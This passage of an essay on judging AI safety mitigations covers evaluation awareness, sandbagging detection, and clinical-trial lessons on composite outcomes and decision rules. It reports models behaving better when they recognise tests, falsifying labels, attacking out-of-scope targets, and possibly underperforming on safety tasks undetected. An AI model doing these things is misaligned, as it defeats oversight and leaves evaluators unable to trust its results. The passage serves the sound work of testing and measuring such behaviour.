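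At the best layer of every model, it did so with an AUROC above 0.7. Given one prompt of each kind, it would therefore rank them correctly more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Yet when the models answered 1,000 MASK questions three times each, a language-model judge found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's answers, and explicit awareness or a strategic response to it in at most 0.2%.

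The two measures also disagreed about which prompts produced awareness. Their correlation stayed below 0.19 at every layer, and for most models it was no higher than a random direction would give. So a model's failure to mention a test is poor evidence that it took the situation for real. The internal measure also has a weakness. Benchmark questions and real conversations differ in style and subject, so a direction that separates them may partly reflect those differences. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which reports eight experiments on 37 open models, warns that safety claims can mislead unless researchers specify which kind of awareness they measured.

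Heidari and colleagues found that ordinary training can increase a model's awareness of being tested, which may be their most relevant finding for mitigations. In Olmo3-32B, the judge flagged at least weak signs of awareness in 0.9% of the base model's answers, 3.4% after training on example answers, and 6.1% in the final reasoning version. A developer should therefore measure awareness in both the treated and the untreated model, even if the mitigation has nothing to do with tests.

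### How system cards qualify their own results

AI companies now report evaluation awareness in system cards, the documents that describe a model's tests and risks at release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the new model as better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also says that a test in which a model reasons about how it will be graded can be treated much like a test whose questions the model saw in training.

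Apollo Research tested Astra for three days in six environments designed to elicit deception or sabotage. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of Apollo's samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that, given this awareness and the short testing period, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. Heidari and colleagues cite an earlier case in which an outside evaluator declined to give any verdict on a frontier model for the same reason.

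Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. The UK AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated cybersecurity exercises and found that it attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that the environment was simulated, the result would be much weaker evidence about how it would treat real systems. But the institute notes that, in earlier incidents, other companies' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their scope. It is running further experiments to find out how much this belief matters.

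Anthropic gives similar cautions. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best scores of any model so far on the company's automated behavioural audit, but adds that its alignment testing "still has limits". Anthropic says that Mythos 5 has significant awareness of being tested and doesn't always state it. It also found that Sonnet 5 stated such awareness much more than earlier models did. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that the company's 2026 risk report goes further, allowing that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

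*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a forum post by cheema (2026), reports that awareness of a test appeared to shape a substantive choice in 36% of audit transcripts for Opus 5.5. The figure was 32% for Opus 5 and 43% for the later Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states review each transcript, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. The percentages count transcripts that scored 6 or higher. In the post, cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates how much, or in which direction, awareness changed Mythos 5.2's behaviour.

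That objection is fair, but the published rates do allow a rough calculation. Suppose that a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and that the cases it recognises are otherwise as risky as the rest. The measured rate is then the ordinary rate multiplied by 1 − a, and a rise in a can explain only a limited fall in measured misbehaviour:

| Measure of awareness | Earlier model | Later model | Largest fall that the rise could explain |
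|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in reasoning, simulated coding tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol: 2.8% | Astra: 9.6% | 7% |
| Stated in reasoning, Apollo's environments | GPT-5.5: 27.7% | Astra: 41.1% | 19% |
| Internal signs tied to a choice, Anthropic's audit | Opus 5: 32% | Opus 5.5: 36% | 6% |

If the measures caught all of the models' awareness of being tested, these limits mean that awareness could explain only a small part of a large improvement. But if actual awareness had risen from 30% to 90%, it could explain an 86% fall in measured misbehaviour. The limits also don't hold if models mostly recognise the cases in which they would otherwise have misbehaved, which is plausible because traps tend to look artificial.

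### Tests built from real use

One remedy is to base tests on real use. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its employees had given to earlier models. It removed the last turn of each conversation, had Astra and Sol each produce a new one, and used a language model to simulate any tool responses. A monitor then rated each result for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4.

Sol received 73 flags at severity 3 or above and Astra received 34, a fall of 53%. Severity 3 covers conduct that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. If the flags are independent, the 95% interval for the fall is roughly 30% to 69%, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed signs of awareness, the fall was about 57%, which is consistent with the small limit in the table.

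The simulation was realistic, but it could still be distinguished from real work to some extent. A judge that saw the original and simulated versions of a task chose Astra's simulated version as the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean that it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's reasoning showed awareness in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. Part of that gap may be due to differences between models, because several earlier models produced the original traffic. The 9.6% is also far below the rates in Apollo's environments, although the tasks and methods differ too much to attribute the lower rate to realism alone.

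A harder problem is that the monitor judged misalignment from the model's written reasoning, which OpenAI found reveals less about misbehaviour in Astra than in earlier models. Part of the fall in flags could therefore come from the monitor missing more misbehaviour. To explain the whole fall, the detection rate would have to drop by more than half, for example from 80% of serious cases to 37%. Such a drop seems unlikely for the most destructive actions, because OpenAI's tests suggest a monitor can usually spot them without reading the reasoning. It is more plausible for misleading reports about completed work.

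Tests on real traffic have other gaps. A test that replaces only the final turn can't show whether a model would have gradually begun to misbehave over the whole conversation. OpenAI's employees may use the model differently from the public, so the company regards the result mainly as a signal about internal use. Neither model received a flag at severity 4, which OpenAI reserves for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. But by the rule of three, 54,218 trials without a severity 4 flag are still compatible with one such action in about 18,000 tasks, even if the monitor misses nothing. The total number of flags also hides differences between types of behavior, such as Astra receiving more flags than Sol for searching for credentials.

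Anthropic has similarly modelled some scenarios on real incidents. According to Kumari, the company thinks the realism of tests still needs work and doesn't regard its current ways of measuring awareness as perfect.

### Changing what the model believes

Researchers can also measure the effect of awareness by changing it. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) describes a small experiment with two Claude models. The task offered a tempting shortcut, and half the runs began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

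| | Cheating without the sentence | Cheating with the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model cheated 40% less than the older one without the sentence and 87% less with it. If Fable 5.2 had been Fable 5.1 plus a mitigation, the developer could have reported either figure as the mitigation's effect. The experiment covers one environment and one change to the prompt. Such tests are expensive to run, so peralice picked the change they considered most telling from an earlier post. peralice calls the findings very tentative, but the design is easy to copy. A developer can run the treated and untreated models with and without such a sentence, and check whether the mitigation still works when nobody mentions a test. This shows how a model responds to being told about a test, which may differ from how it responds when it recognises one by itself.

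Suppressing awareness would be more direct, but there is little evidence that it works. Heidari and colleagues added the direction they had found to the activations of four models as the models answered. Pushing towards "evaluation" made the models talk more about being tested, by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Pushing the other way did not consistently reduce such talk, which was already close to zero. Strong pushes also damaged the models, and one model began to return empty answers. An evaluator who suppressed awareness this way would have to check that any change in misbehaviour didn't come from the damage.

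### Looking for improbable patterns of answers

A model that behaves well on only some parts of a test may be detectable from its answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried to detect such behavior with a person-fit statistic, which psychologists use to find exam candidates who cheat or answer carelessly. The statistic builds on item response theory, which estimates each model's chance of passing each prompt.

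Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing one prompt and a 20% chance of passing another. The probability that it passes only the first is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%, and the probability that it passes only the second is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. Both results give a score of one out of two, but the second is much less likely. The person-fit statistic measures how improbable the whole set of answers is for a model of that ability.

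To create known cases of sandbagging, the researchers told models in a system prompt that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. Sandbagging usually means deliberate underperformance, but here the instruction made models look safer than they normally were. The instruction applied to every prompt, only to the model's weakest category of harm, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. The researchers used 196 HarmBench prompts and set the threshold so that it would flag 10% of ordinary models.

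| Where the model was extra cautious | Flagged by person-fit |
|---|---|
| Weakest category only | 90% |
| Only after a trigger phrase | 97% |
| Every prompt | 35% |

The first check detected at least 80% of cases of the two selective kinds under each of the three wordings tested. Uniform caution was harder to detect because it looks like the normal behaviour of a stricter model. A second check, which compared a model's ability with an earlier estimate, flagged 84% of the uniform cases. Together, the two checks caught 94% to 97% of each kind.

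The second check is of little use for judging a mitigation, though, because a mitigation is supposed to change the model's ability. A large shift could mean that the model has become safer or only more cautious in tests. Person-fit can also mislead, because training that actually fixed one category of harm might produce the same uneven pattern as selective caution.

Most flags can be false alarms if few models are selectively cautious. Suppose 50 of 1,000 models were. A test with 90% detection and a 10% false alarm rate would flag 45 of them, along with 95 of the 950 ordinary models, so only about a third of the flagged models would be real cases. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate, but not to reject the mitigation.

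Success on prompted cases may not carry over to models that do this unprompted. A prompted model follows one simple instruction from the researchers, and its behaviour changes abruptly when the instruction applies. A model that acquired the tendency in training might show it less regularly. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues acknowledge that their cases may be easier to catch than scheming models, whose answers could vary more across datasets, and they did not test models trained to avoid detection. They could calculate a detection rate because they knew which runs were affected, which nobody knows for unprompted cases.

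The reference data are a further problem because they come from tests. Person-fit compares a model's answers with those that other models gave to the same benchmark. If many of those models were more cautious in tests than in use, that caution would count as normal, and a model that behaved the same way would fit the pattern well.

Underperformance can be hard to catch even when the model has been told to do it. When OpenAI instructed Astra to underperform, the model could do so without its monitors noticing. According to the news outlet Transformer, OpenAI wrote that if Astra tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". This shows that Astra can underperform undetected, but not that it tends to. However, one OpenAI researcher who works on monitoring has said he is very worried that Astra already underperforms on safety tasks it dislikes.

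## What have clinical trials learned about composite outcomes?

Clinical researchers have combined outcomes for decades, and reviewers have checked hundreds of their trials. A composite outcome usually means the share of patients who have at least one of several events, such as death, a heart attack or a stroke. It has no stated weights, and every patient with an event counts once, whichever event it was, so common events tend to have the most influence on the result.

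### Why trials combine outcomes

A trial's ability to detect an effect depends mainly on how many events occur. For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% level, with two groups of equal size:

events needed ≈ 31.4 / (ln r)²

Here r is the risk in the treated group divided by the risk in the untreated group. A trial of a treatment that cuts the risk by a quarter (r = 0.75) needs about 380 events. That takes about 21,700 patients if 2% of untreated patients have the event, and about 4,300 if 10% do.

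Better medical care has made many of these events rarer. According to *Unstable Angina as a Component of Primary Composite Endpoints*, a cardiovascular trial with a single outcome would now probably be unreasonably long or large, so recent trials almost always use composites. In The Scientist's *Composite Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, a cardiologist describes a hypothetical trial that needs 40,000 patients if it counts only heart attacks. Adding hospital admissions cuts this to 20,000, and adding operations to restore blood flow cuts it to 5,000.

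These reductions in trial size depend on the treatment also reducing the added events. Suppose it cuts a 2% risk by a quarter, and the researchers add events that affect another 8% of patients but aren't changed by the treatment. The combined risk falls only from 10% to 9.5%, and the trial needs about 122,000 patients instead of 21,700. A safety index can lose sensitivity in the same way if the mitigation changes only one of its outcomes.

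With a composite, investigators also don't have to pick one harm among several that matter, and a single test of the combined outcome gives them only one chance of a false success.

### An improvement that comes only from admissions

Suppose a trial gives 1,000 patients a treatment and 1,000 a placebo. The table counts each patient once, under their worst event.

| Worst event | Placebo | Treatment |
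|---|---|---|
| Death | 30 | 33 |
| Heart attack | 40 | 40 |
| Hospital admission | 130 | 77 |
| Any of the three | 200 | 150 |

The composite falls by a quarter, from 20% to 15%, and the 95% interval for the difference (1.7 to 8.3 percentage points) excludes zero. The whole improvement comes from hospital admissions, and the treatment group has three more deaths, a difference that could easily be chance. A report could still accurately state that the treatment reduced "death, heart attack or hospital admission".

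*Validity of composite end points in clinical trials* (Montori, Permanyer-Miralda and colleagues, 2005) describes the TIME trial, which compared drugs with an invasive strategy that could include restoring blood flow to the heart, in 301 people aged 75 or over with angina. In the invasive group, 25.5% died, had a heart attack or were admitted to hospital with an acute heart problem, compared with 64.2% of those on drugs. The invasive group had 78 fewer admissions and six fewer heart attacks, but five more deaths. Quality of life after a year was no different between the groups.

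### What the systematic reviews found

Freemantle and colleagues (2003), in *Composite outcomes in randomized trials*, reviewed 167 trials with 300,276 patients, published in nine journals from 1997 to 2001. Every trial had a composite primary outcome that included death from any cause. In 60 trials the composite improved or worsened significantly but mortality did not, while in 19 both did. (The review's five categories add up to 170 trials, so at least one count must be slightly off or overlap with another.)

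Investigators often choose a composite outcome because they expect too few deaths to test the effect on mortality alone. The 60 trials therefore leave that effect uncertain, but Freemantle and colleagues found that reports often implied that the composite result applied to each component.

Ferreira-González, Permanyer-Miralda and colleagues (2007), in *Problems with use of composite end points in cardiovascular trials*, reviewed 114 trials published in six journals from January 2002 to June 2003. They sorted the components of each trial's composite outcome into five levels of importance to patients. On average, treatment reduced deaths by 8% and the least important events by 33%. Deaths were also less common than milder events, with a median rate of 3.3% in the control groups, compared with 12.3% for events of moderate importance and 8.0% for minor ones.

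The reviewers then examined 46 composites that mixed serious and milder events and reported enough detail. The result was statistically significant for 27 of them. When the reviewers counted only fatal, critical and major events, seven remained significant, so the other 20 depended on the milder components. Lost statistical power again explains some of this drop, since removing common events makes any effect harder to detect. But the effects on serious outcomes were also smaller, which suggests that lost power does not explain all of it. Another limitation is that eleven doctors ranked the events, and patients might have ranked some differently.

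Reporting made the problem harder to see. Cordoba, Schwartz and colleagues (2010), in *Definition, reporting, and interpretation of composite outcomes in clinical trials*, reviewed 40 trials published in 2008 and found that:

- 28 combined components of unequal importance, and 20 of these put death together with hospital admission
- 13 changed the definition of the composite between the abstract, methods and results, five of them in a major way
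- 16 had a significant result for the composite but not for its most important component, and 11 of those 16 had an abstract that wrongly implied an effect on both.

Four trials disclosed that they had created a composite after the fact. In three of them, the planned composite was not statistically significant but the new one was. One cardiovascular trial's table left out the death of any patient who had first had another event in the composite.

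Composites also give investigators far more ways to switch outcomes. Cordoba and colleagues calculate that nine events can form 502 combinations of two or more, of which about 25 would be significant by chance at the 5% level. A developer with eight benchmarks could form 247 combinations, and more by weighting the benchmarks differently.

Later evidence suggests that reporting has improved little, although the reviews cover different fields. Ferreira-González and colleagues found complete data on the components in 68% of trials. A more recent review, *Composite outcome measures in high-impact critical care randomised controlled trials*, found complete data in 65%.

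### When a composite can be interpreted

Montori and colleagues propose judging a composite outcome by whether its components matter about equally to patients, occur about equally often, and respond to the treatment by similar proportions. For the last criterion, investigators need both a biological reason to expect similar effects and data that show them.

The HOPE trial of the drug ramipril comes close to passing all three tests. Cardiovascular deaths fell from 8.1% to 6.1%, heart attacks from 12.3% to 9.9%, and strokes from 4.9% to 3.4%. All three outcomes are serious, and the relative reductions ranged from 20% to 32%. The TIME trial fails all three. A good biological argument for combining outcomes doesn't guarantee that a treatment will affect them similarly. In a trial of the blood-pressure drug losartan, the argument for combining heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths was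 similar to one that Montori and colleagues accept elsewhere, but strokes fell by 25% while heart attacks rose by 7%.

The US FDA takes a similar position in its non-binding guidance on multiple endpoints. It advises investigators to choose components of reasonably similar clinical importance and to report the results for each one, and it calls examining each component "always necessary". A bad result on an important component doesn't change the composite's statistical significance, but it can cast doubt on whether the treatment is worthwhile.

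According to the FDA, investigators need no statistical correction if they only want to show how each component contributed to the composite result. If they want to claim that a drug also reduces deaths, they should name that test in advance and correct for the extra chance of error.

It also recommends counting the events that follow a patient's first event. In a trial of losartan for kidney disease, 52% of patients' first events were a doubling of creatinine (a blood marker of poor kidney function), 19% were kidney failure and 29% were deaths. A patient whose creatinine doubled and who later died is counted only under creatinine in these figures.

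When an improvement on one outcome can't make up for failure on another, the FDA suggests co-primary endpoints, where the treatment succeeds only if it improves all of them. A migraine drug, for example, might have to relieve both the pain and the patient's most bothersome other symptom, such as nausea. Requiring success on every endpoint doesn't increase the risk of a false success, but it makes a real benefit easier to miss. If a trial has an 80% chance of detecting each of two independent effects, it has only a 64% chance of detecting both. The FDA doesn't accept a looser significance threshold to offset this, so investigators need more patients.

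### Surrogate outcomes and the CAST trial

All these rules assume that the components are harms that patients would recognise. A surrogate outcome is a proxy for such a harm, as blood pressure is for strokes. It usually changes sooner and in more patients, so trials can be smaller and shorter. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)* cites an audit of 106 trials with composite outcomes, 28% of which included at least one surrogate in the composite.

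The best-known warning against surrogates is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). People who have extra, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and the trial tested whether suppressing those beats with drugs would save lives. According to the Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, the trial randomised only patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, so the treatment had already succeeded on the surrogate.

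The investigators stopped two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, because too many patients on them were dying. Journal Watch (1991) reports that in the final count, after an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 people treated.

In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict definition of a valid surrogate. A test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the true outcome. The most demanding condition he derived from this is:

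P(outcome | surrogate, treatment) = P(outcome | surrogate)

Once doctors know a patient's surrogate result, knowing whether the patient had the treatment should not help them predict the outcome. This can be true only if the surrogate reflects the treatment's whole effect on the outcome.

A made-up example shows why a strong correlation is not enough. Suppose 2% of patients die if their extra beats stop and 5% die if they continue. The beats stop in 20% of patients on placebo, so 4.4% of that group die. A drug that stops them in 90% of patients should reduce deaths to 2.3%. But if the drug also adds five percentage points to everyone's risk of death in some other way, 7.3% die. Within each group, patients whose beats stop still die less often than the others, so the correlation remains even though the drug increases deaths overall.

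It is hard to show that a surrogate meets Prentice's condition. Researchers need large trials that measure the true outcome, which is the expense they hoped to avoid. Even if those trials find no remaining effect of treatment, they can't prove that none exists. Researchers also have to compare patients from different treatment groups who ended up with the same surrogate result, and randomisation doesn't guarantee that those patients were alike at the start. A surrogate that works for one drug may also fail for another with different side effects.

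### The win ratio

The win ratio accounts for the unequal importance of components by ranking them. In its simplest form, investigators compare every treated patient with every untreated one, starting with death. If one patient died first while both were under observation, the other wins. If neither died in that time, the one who stayed out of hospital longer wins. Otherwise they tie. The win ratio is the number of wins for treated patients divided by the number of losses.

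Suppose that a trial follows three patients in each group for a year:

| | Untreated, no event | Untreated, admitted in month 3 | Untreated, died in month 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated, no event | Tie | Win | Win |
| Treated, admitted in month 8 | Loss | Win | Win |
| Treated, died in month 10 | Loss | Loss | Win |

There are five wins, three losses and one tie, so the win ratio is 5/3, or 1.67. An ordinary composite that ignored timing would show no difference, because two patients in each group had an event.

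*The win ratio in cardiology trials* (Pocock, Gregson and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the method's main advantage with the PARTNER trial, which compared a new type of heart-valve implant with standard care in 358 patients. An ordinary analysis of each patient's first event would have ignored 61 deaths that came after a return to hospital. The win ratio included those deaths and came out at 1.87. Treated patients won 26.8 percentage points more of the comparisons than they lost, and deaths accounted for 18.6 of those points.

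But a win on admissions still counts as much as a win on death. Applying the method to the earlier example of 1,000 patients per group, and ignoring when the events happened, gives:

| Decided by | Wins for treatment | Losses | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 2.9% | 3.2% | −0.3 |
| Heart attack | 3.7% | 3.7% | 0.0 |
| Hospital admission | 11.1% | 6.2% | +4.9 |
| Total | 17.7% | 13.1% | +4.6 |

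The win ratio is 1.35 in favour of a treatment that prevented only admissions. Counting all three events equally would give 1.42, so ranking death first hardly changes the result. When most patients survive, most of the comparisons depend on the lower-ranked events.

In *Fallacies of Using the Win Ratio in Cardiovascular Trials*, Ajufo, Nayak and Mehra (2023) criticize TRILUMINATE, a trial of a heart-valve repair, because the benefit behind its win ratio of 1.48 came almost entirely from a quality-of-life questionnaire, and the patients knew whether they had received the repair. Those who had received it did slightly worse on hospital admissions.

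Ajufo and colleagues also object that the win ratio ignores ties, which made up 38% of the comparisons in that trial. They prefer the win odds, which count each tie as half a win for each side and lower the result from 1.48 to 1.28. Pocock and colleagues reply that the win odds offer little insight, and recommend reporting the difference between the percentages of wins and losses alongside the win ratio. That seems better, because readers can see the difference at each level, as in the table above. The win odds for the made-up trial would be 1.10, which is lower than its win ratio but still doesn't show where the benefit came from.

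Longer hierarchies can make the problem worse. DAPA-MI, a trial of the drug dapagliflozin after heart attacks, had too few events for its original outcome. Without knowing which group was doing better, the investigators replaced it with a hierarchy of seven outcomes, with weight loss ranked last. The win ratio was 1.34 and statistically significant, although the original outcome showed no effect, and weight loss contributed most of the wins. Pocock and colleagues doubt that this was a meaningful benefit, since doctors already knew that the drug reduces weight.

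### How far the lessons apply to AI

The findings of the medical reviews apply most directly to safety scores that combine different kinds of failure. A pooled rate of bad answers, such as the one behind AILuminate's overall grade, works like a medical composite because common failures can outweigh rarer, more dangerous ones. An average of separate benchmark scores need not give common failures more weight, since a rare failure can have its own benchmark and weight. Either score can still improve because of one minor outcome, and publishing the components would reveal this.

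Publishing the components of a composite outcome is easier in AI than in medicine. A patient who dies can't have a later heart attack, and each patient in an ordinary trial receives only one of the treatments. A developer can give every prompt to both the treated and the untreated model and record every outcome. *The win ratio* (Wang, Ariti and colleagues, 2011) describes an early version of the win ratio that paired patients of similar risk. Testing both models on every prompt is similar, except that the two models face exactly the same case.

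A shortage of events, the usual reason for using a composite, is often less of a problem too. To detect a mitigation that halves a 1% failure rate, a developer needs about 8,700 answers across the two models, which automated tests can produce cheaply. If the failure occurs once in 100,000 answers, the developer needs about 8.7 million. Combining related failures may still make sense when failures are that rare, or when testing requires long audits or expert graders, which remain expensive. But extra answers only make the result more certain for one trained model. To show that the method works in general, a developer needs to train several models with it, just as a drug trial needs more than one patient.

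The analogy between clinical trials and AI benchmarks is weakest in what they measure. The cardiovascular reviews mostly concern deaths, heart attacks and admissions, which are real harms even when they differ in importance. Most AI benchmarks are closer to the extra heartbeats in CAST, which were a surrogate for harm. Averaging ten of them produces a composite of surrogates, and checking each component won't show whether any predicts harm in use. Prentice's condition would require two models with the same benchmark score to be equally harmful in deployment, whether or not either had received the mitigation. The condition would fail if the mitigation taught a model to recognise tests. Developers can seldom check the condition because they rarely have good data on harm in deployment.

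Composites may also be more misleading in AI than medicine's record suggests, because developers, automated researchers and the models they train can all adapt to the score. In a clinical trial, patients may report feeling better because they know they had the treatment, as perhaps happened in TRILUMINATE, and investigators may pick a flattering composite, but the disease itself doesn't adapt to which events the trial counts. The difference may be especially large when the developer used the composite to build the mitigation as well as to judge it.

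## What can be used besides one score or one average?

A developer can decide whether a mitigation works without combining its results into one score. Mitigations A and B, which tied earlier on an equal-weight average, show how much the choice of decision rule matters. A scored 0.90 on harm resistance, 0.40 on helpfulness and 0.50 on the audit, while B scored 0.60 on all three. The untreated model scored 0.50, 0.70 and 0.50, in the same order.

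| Rule | How the developer decides | Result for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| One primary measure with gates | Discard any mitigation that misses a limit on another outcome, then compare the rest on the primary measure | B wins if helpfulness must be at least 0.50 |
| Several primary measures | Require an improvement on every one | Neither succeeds, because both are less helpful than the untreated model |
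| Ordered comparison | Compare the gravest outcome first and move to the next only after a tie | A wins if harm resistance comes first |
| Frontier | Discard any option that another equals or beats on every outcome and beats on at least one | A, B and the untreated model all remain |
| Full profile | Show every outcome to named people, who decide | Depends on their judgement |

### One primary measure with gates

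Suppose the primary measure is harm resistance and the gate requires helpfulness of at least 0.50. A fails the gate, and B succeeds with a gain of ten points over the untreated model. Any trade is acceptable as long as helpfulness stays at or above 0.50, so a mitigation could give up 20 points of helpfulness for one point of harm resistance. Any mitigation below 0.50 fails, so one that scored 0.99 on harm resistance and 0.49 on helpfulness would lose to B.

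The choice of limit can change which option wins, much as the choice of weights can in an average. If the developer had set the limit at 0.40, A would have passed and won. But a limit is easier to discuss than a weight, because people can say whether they would accept a model that refuses half of the harmless requests in a test.

Measurement error can change whether a model passes when its true score is near the limit. A model with a true helpfulness of 0.48 has about a 38% chance of scoring 0.50 or more on a test of 100 prompts. If a team submitted it three times, with fresh prompts each time, it would have about a three in four chance of passing at least once.

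Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes a stricter test, in which a system would need a minimum score on each of five dimensions, including risk, human control and auditability. For safety-critical uses, the lower end of each score's confidence interval would also have to meet the minimum. The scheme is one researcher's untested proposal, but the confidence-interval rule would be easy to adopt. With 100 prompts, the model at 0.48 would have only about a 1% chance of passing it.

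The stricter gate requires more data. If B's true helpfulness is 0.60, B would pass only about half the time with 100 prompts, and 98% of the time with 400. Adding gates also makes a good mitigation more likely to fail. One that has a 90% chance of passing each of five independent gates has only a 59% chance of passing them all.

Developers can game gates by choosing easy prompts or leaving out an outcome they expect to get worse. Even when developers don't game a gate, optimisation tends to use up whatever loss the gate allows. For example, both winners of the automated searches over ten safety outcomes only just passed the gate on over-refusal.

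### How much loss is acceptable?

A gate can also limit the loss compared with the untreated model. A non-inferiority margin is the largest loss on an outcome that the developer will tolerate, fixed before the test. The mitigation passes if:

lower end of the 95% interval for the change > −margin

With a margin of five points, the data must rule out a loss of five points or more. B is ten points less helpful than the untreated model, so it would fail this test even though it passes the gate at 0.50.

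Many developers use a weaker condition, "no significant loss", which a mitigation passes unless the whole interval lies below zero. In the table, the untreated model answers 70% of harmless requests, and the developer tests the treated and untreated models on separate samples of equal size.

| Prompts per model | Observed change (points) | 95% interval | No significant loss | Five-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
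| 100 | −10 | −23.1 to +3.1 | Pass | Fail |
| 1,000 | −2 | −6.1 to +2.1 | Pass | Fail |
| 10,000 | −2 | −3.3 to −0.7 | Fail | Pass |

If the criterion is "no significant loss", a mitigation can pass despite a ten-point fall because the test is too small to detect it. With a large enough test, a mitigation can also fail over a two-point fall that the developer has already called tolerable. A team that wants its mitigation to pass therefore has a reason to run fewer prompts. If the mitigation must instead be shown to stay within a margin of tolerable loss, a small test makes a harmless mitigation more likely to fail, so the team has a reason to run more prompts.

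Chen and colleagues used an even more lenient gate on capability, disqualifying a method only if the trained model's 95% interval lay entirely below the untreated model's. Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the scores is significant. If the intervals are equally wide, the score has to fall about 41% further to separate them than to show up in a direct test of the difference. This is partly why their gate could miss losses of more than ten points.

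A narrow margin can require many prompts. If the untreated model answers 70% of harmless requests and the mitigation causes no loss, the developer needs about 1,320 prompts per model for an 80% chance of passing a five-point margin, and about 8,240 for a two-point margin. Giving both models the same prompts greatly reduces the number needed. If the two models' results differ on only 10% of the prompts, in equal numbers each way, about 314 prompts are enough for the five-point margin.

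Choosing the margin is a value judgement, like choosing a weight, and a developer can pass almost any mitigation by making the margin generous. Small losses can also accumulate. If five successive mitigations each lower helpfulness by three points, the total loss is 15 points, even though each might pass when compared with the version before it. The developer can prevent this by continuing to compare new versions with one fixed earlier model.

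### Requiring every measure to succeed

A developer might instead name several primary measures and claim success only if all of them improve. Drug trials with co-primary endpoints use this rule. A large gain on one measure can't make up for a failure on another. Mitigation A gains 40 points on harm resistance but fails because its audit result doesn't change and its helpfulness falls. Mitigation B fails only because its helpfulness doesn't improve, so it would have succeeded if the developer had named only harm resistance and the audit.

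The main cost is statistical power, the chance that a test detects a real effect. Three independent tests with 80% power each will all succeed only 51% of the time, even if the mitigation improves all three outcomes:

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512

With ten measures, each tested at 80% power, the chance that every test succeeds is 11%. To raise that chance to 80% with three measures, each test needs about 93% power, which takes roughly 50% more prompts. That may cost little on an automated benchmark, but 50% more long audits could be a serious expense. The loss of power is smaller if the tests' errors are positively correlated, since the tests then tend to succeed or fail together. Developers should not count on such correlation, because separate sets of prompts mostly give separate errors.

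In return, the rule protects well against false claims. A mitigation that truly fails on even one measure can pass only by luck on that measure, and the chance of this is at most 2.5% in a conventional two-sided test. The protection weakens if a team tries many mitigations and reports one that passed.

Teams can also choose three measures that are nearly the same. A model that refuses more often would improve on three refusal benchmarks at once, and the team could report this as three successes. Tiny improvements also count as successes unless the developer sets a minimum improvement for each measure.

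A developer can require improvement on some outcomes and only non-inferiority on the rest. This suits safety work because few people expect a jailbreak defence to make a model more helpful. They mainly want it not to reduce helpfulness much.

### Gravest outcome first

The developer can rank the outcomes by severity and compare two mitigations on the most severe one. The developer chooses the mitigation that does better on that outcome, and considers the next outcome only if the two tie. This rule compares the overall results of the two mitigations, whereas the win ratio applies the same idea to pairs of patients.

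Another option is to compare mitigations on the most important measure first and use the others only to break ties. If harm resistance comes first, A beats B, and would do so even if it refused every harmless request. If the audit comes first, B wins. This rule never accepts more of a graver harm in exchange for less of a lesser one, so preventing one poisoning outweighs any number of nurses who can't get an answer. Few people would accept that without a minimum standard for helpfulness.

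Exact ties are rare, so developers need to decide how small a difference counts as one. A tolerance can produce a circle, however. Suppose differences of up to five points count as ties on harm resistance, and helpfulness comes next:

| Mitigation | Harm resistance | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| D | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| E | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| F | 0.84 | 0.60 |

D and E tie on harm resistance, so E wins on helpfulness. F beats E in the same way. But D beats F outright, by six points on harm resistance, so the winner depends on the order in which the developer compares them. One solution is to keep every mitigation within five points of the highest harm-resistance score and choose the most helpful of those, which would select E.

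The most serious failures tend to be the rarest, so the most important comparison has the least data. The developer would need about 235,000 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from two dangerous answers in 10,000 to one in 10,000. With fewer answers, the models will often look tied on dangerous answers, and the choice between them will depend on a less serious outcome.

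Someone must also decide which outcomes are severe. Yu and colleagues found that the few safety benchmarks that justify their severity levels draw on earlier research, industry standards or AI usage policies. Others rely on the benchmark makers' judgement or labels from a language model, or give no reason. A developer could exploit this freedom by moving an awkward failure to a lower level, or by widening the tolerance on the most severe outcome until every comparison on it is a tie. Saparning would allow ordered comparison for national-security systems, with control and auditability first, but would require the rule to be written down and versioned so nobody could change it after seeing the result.

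### Mitigations that no other beats

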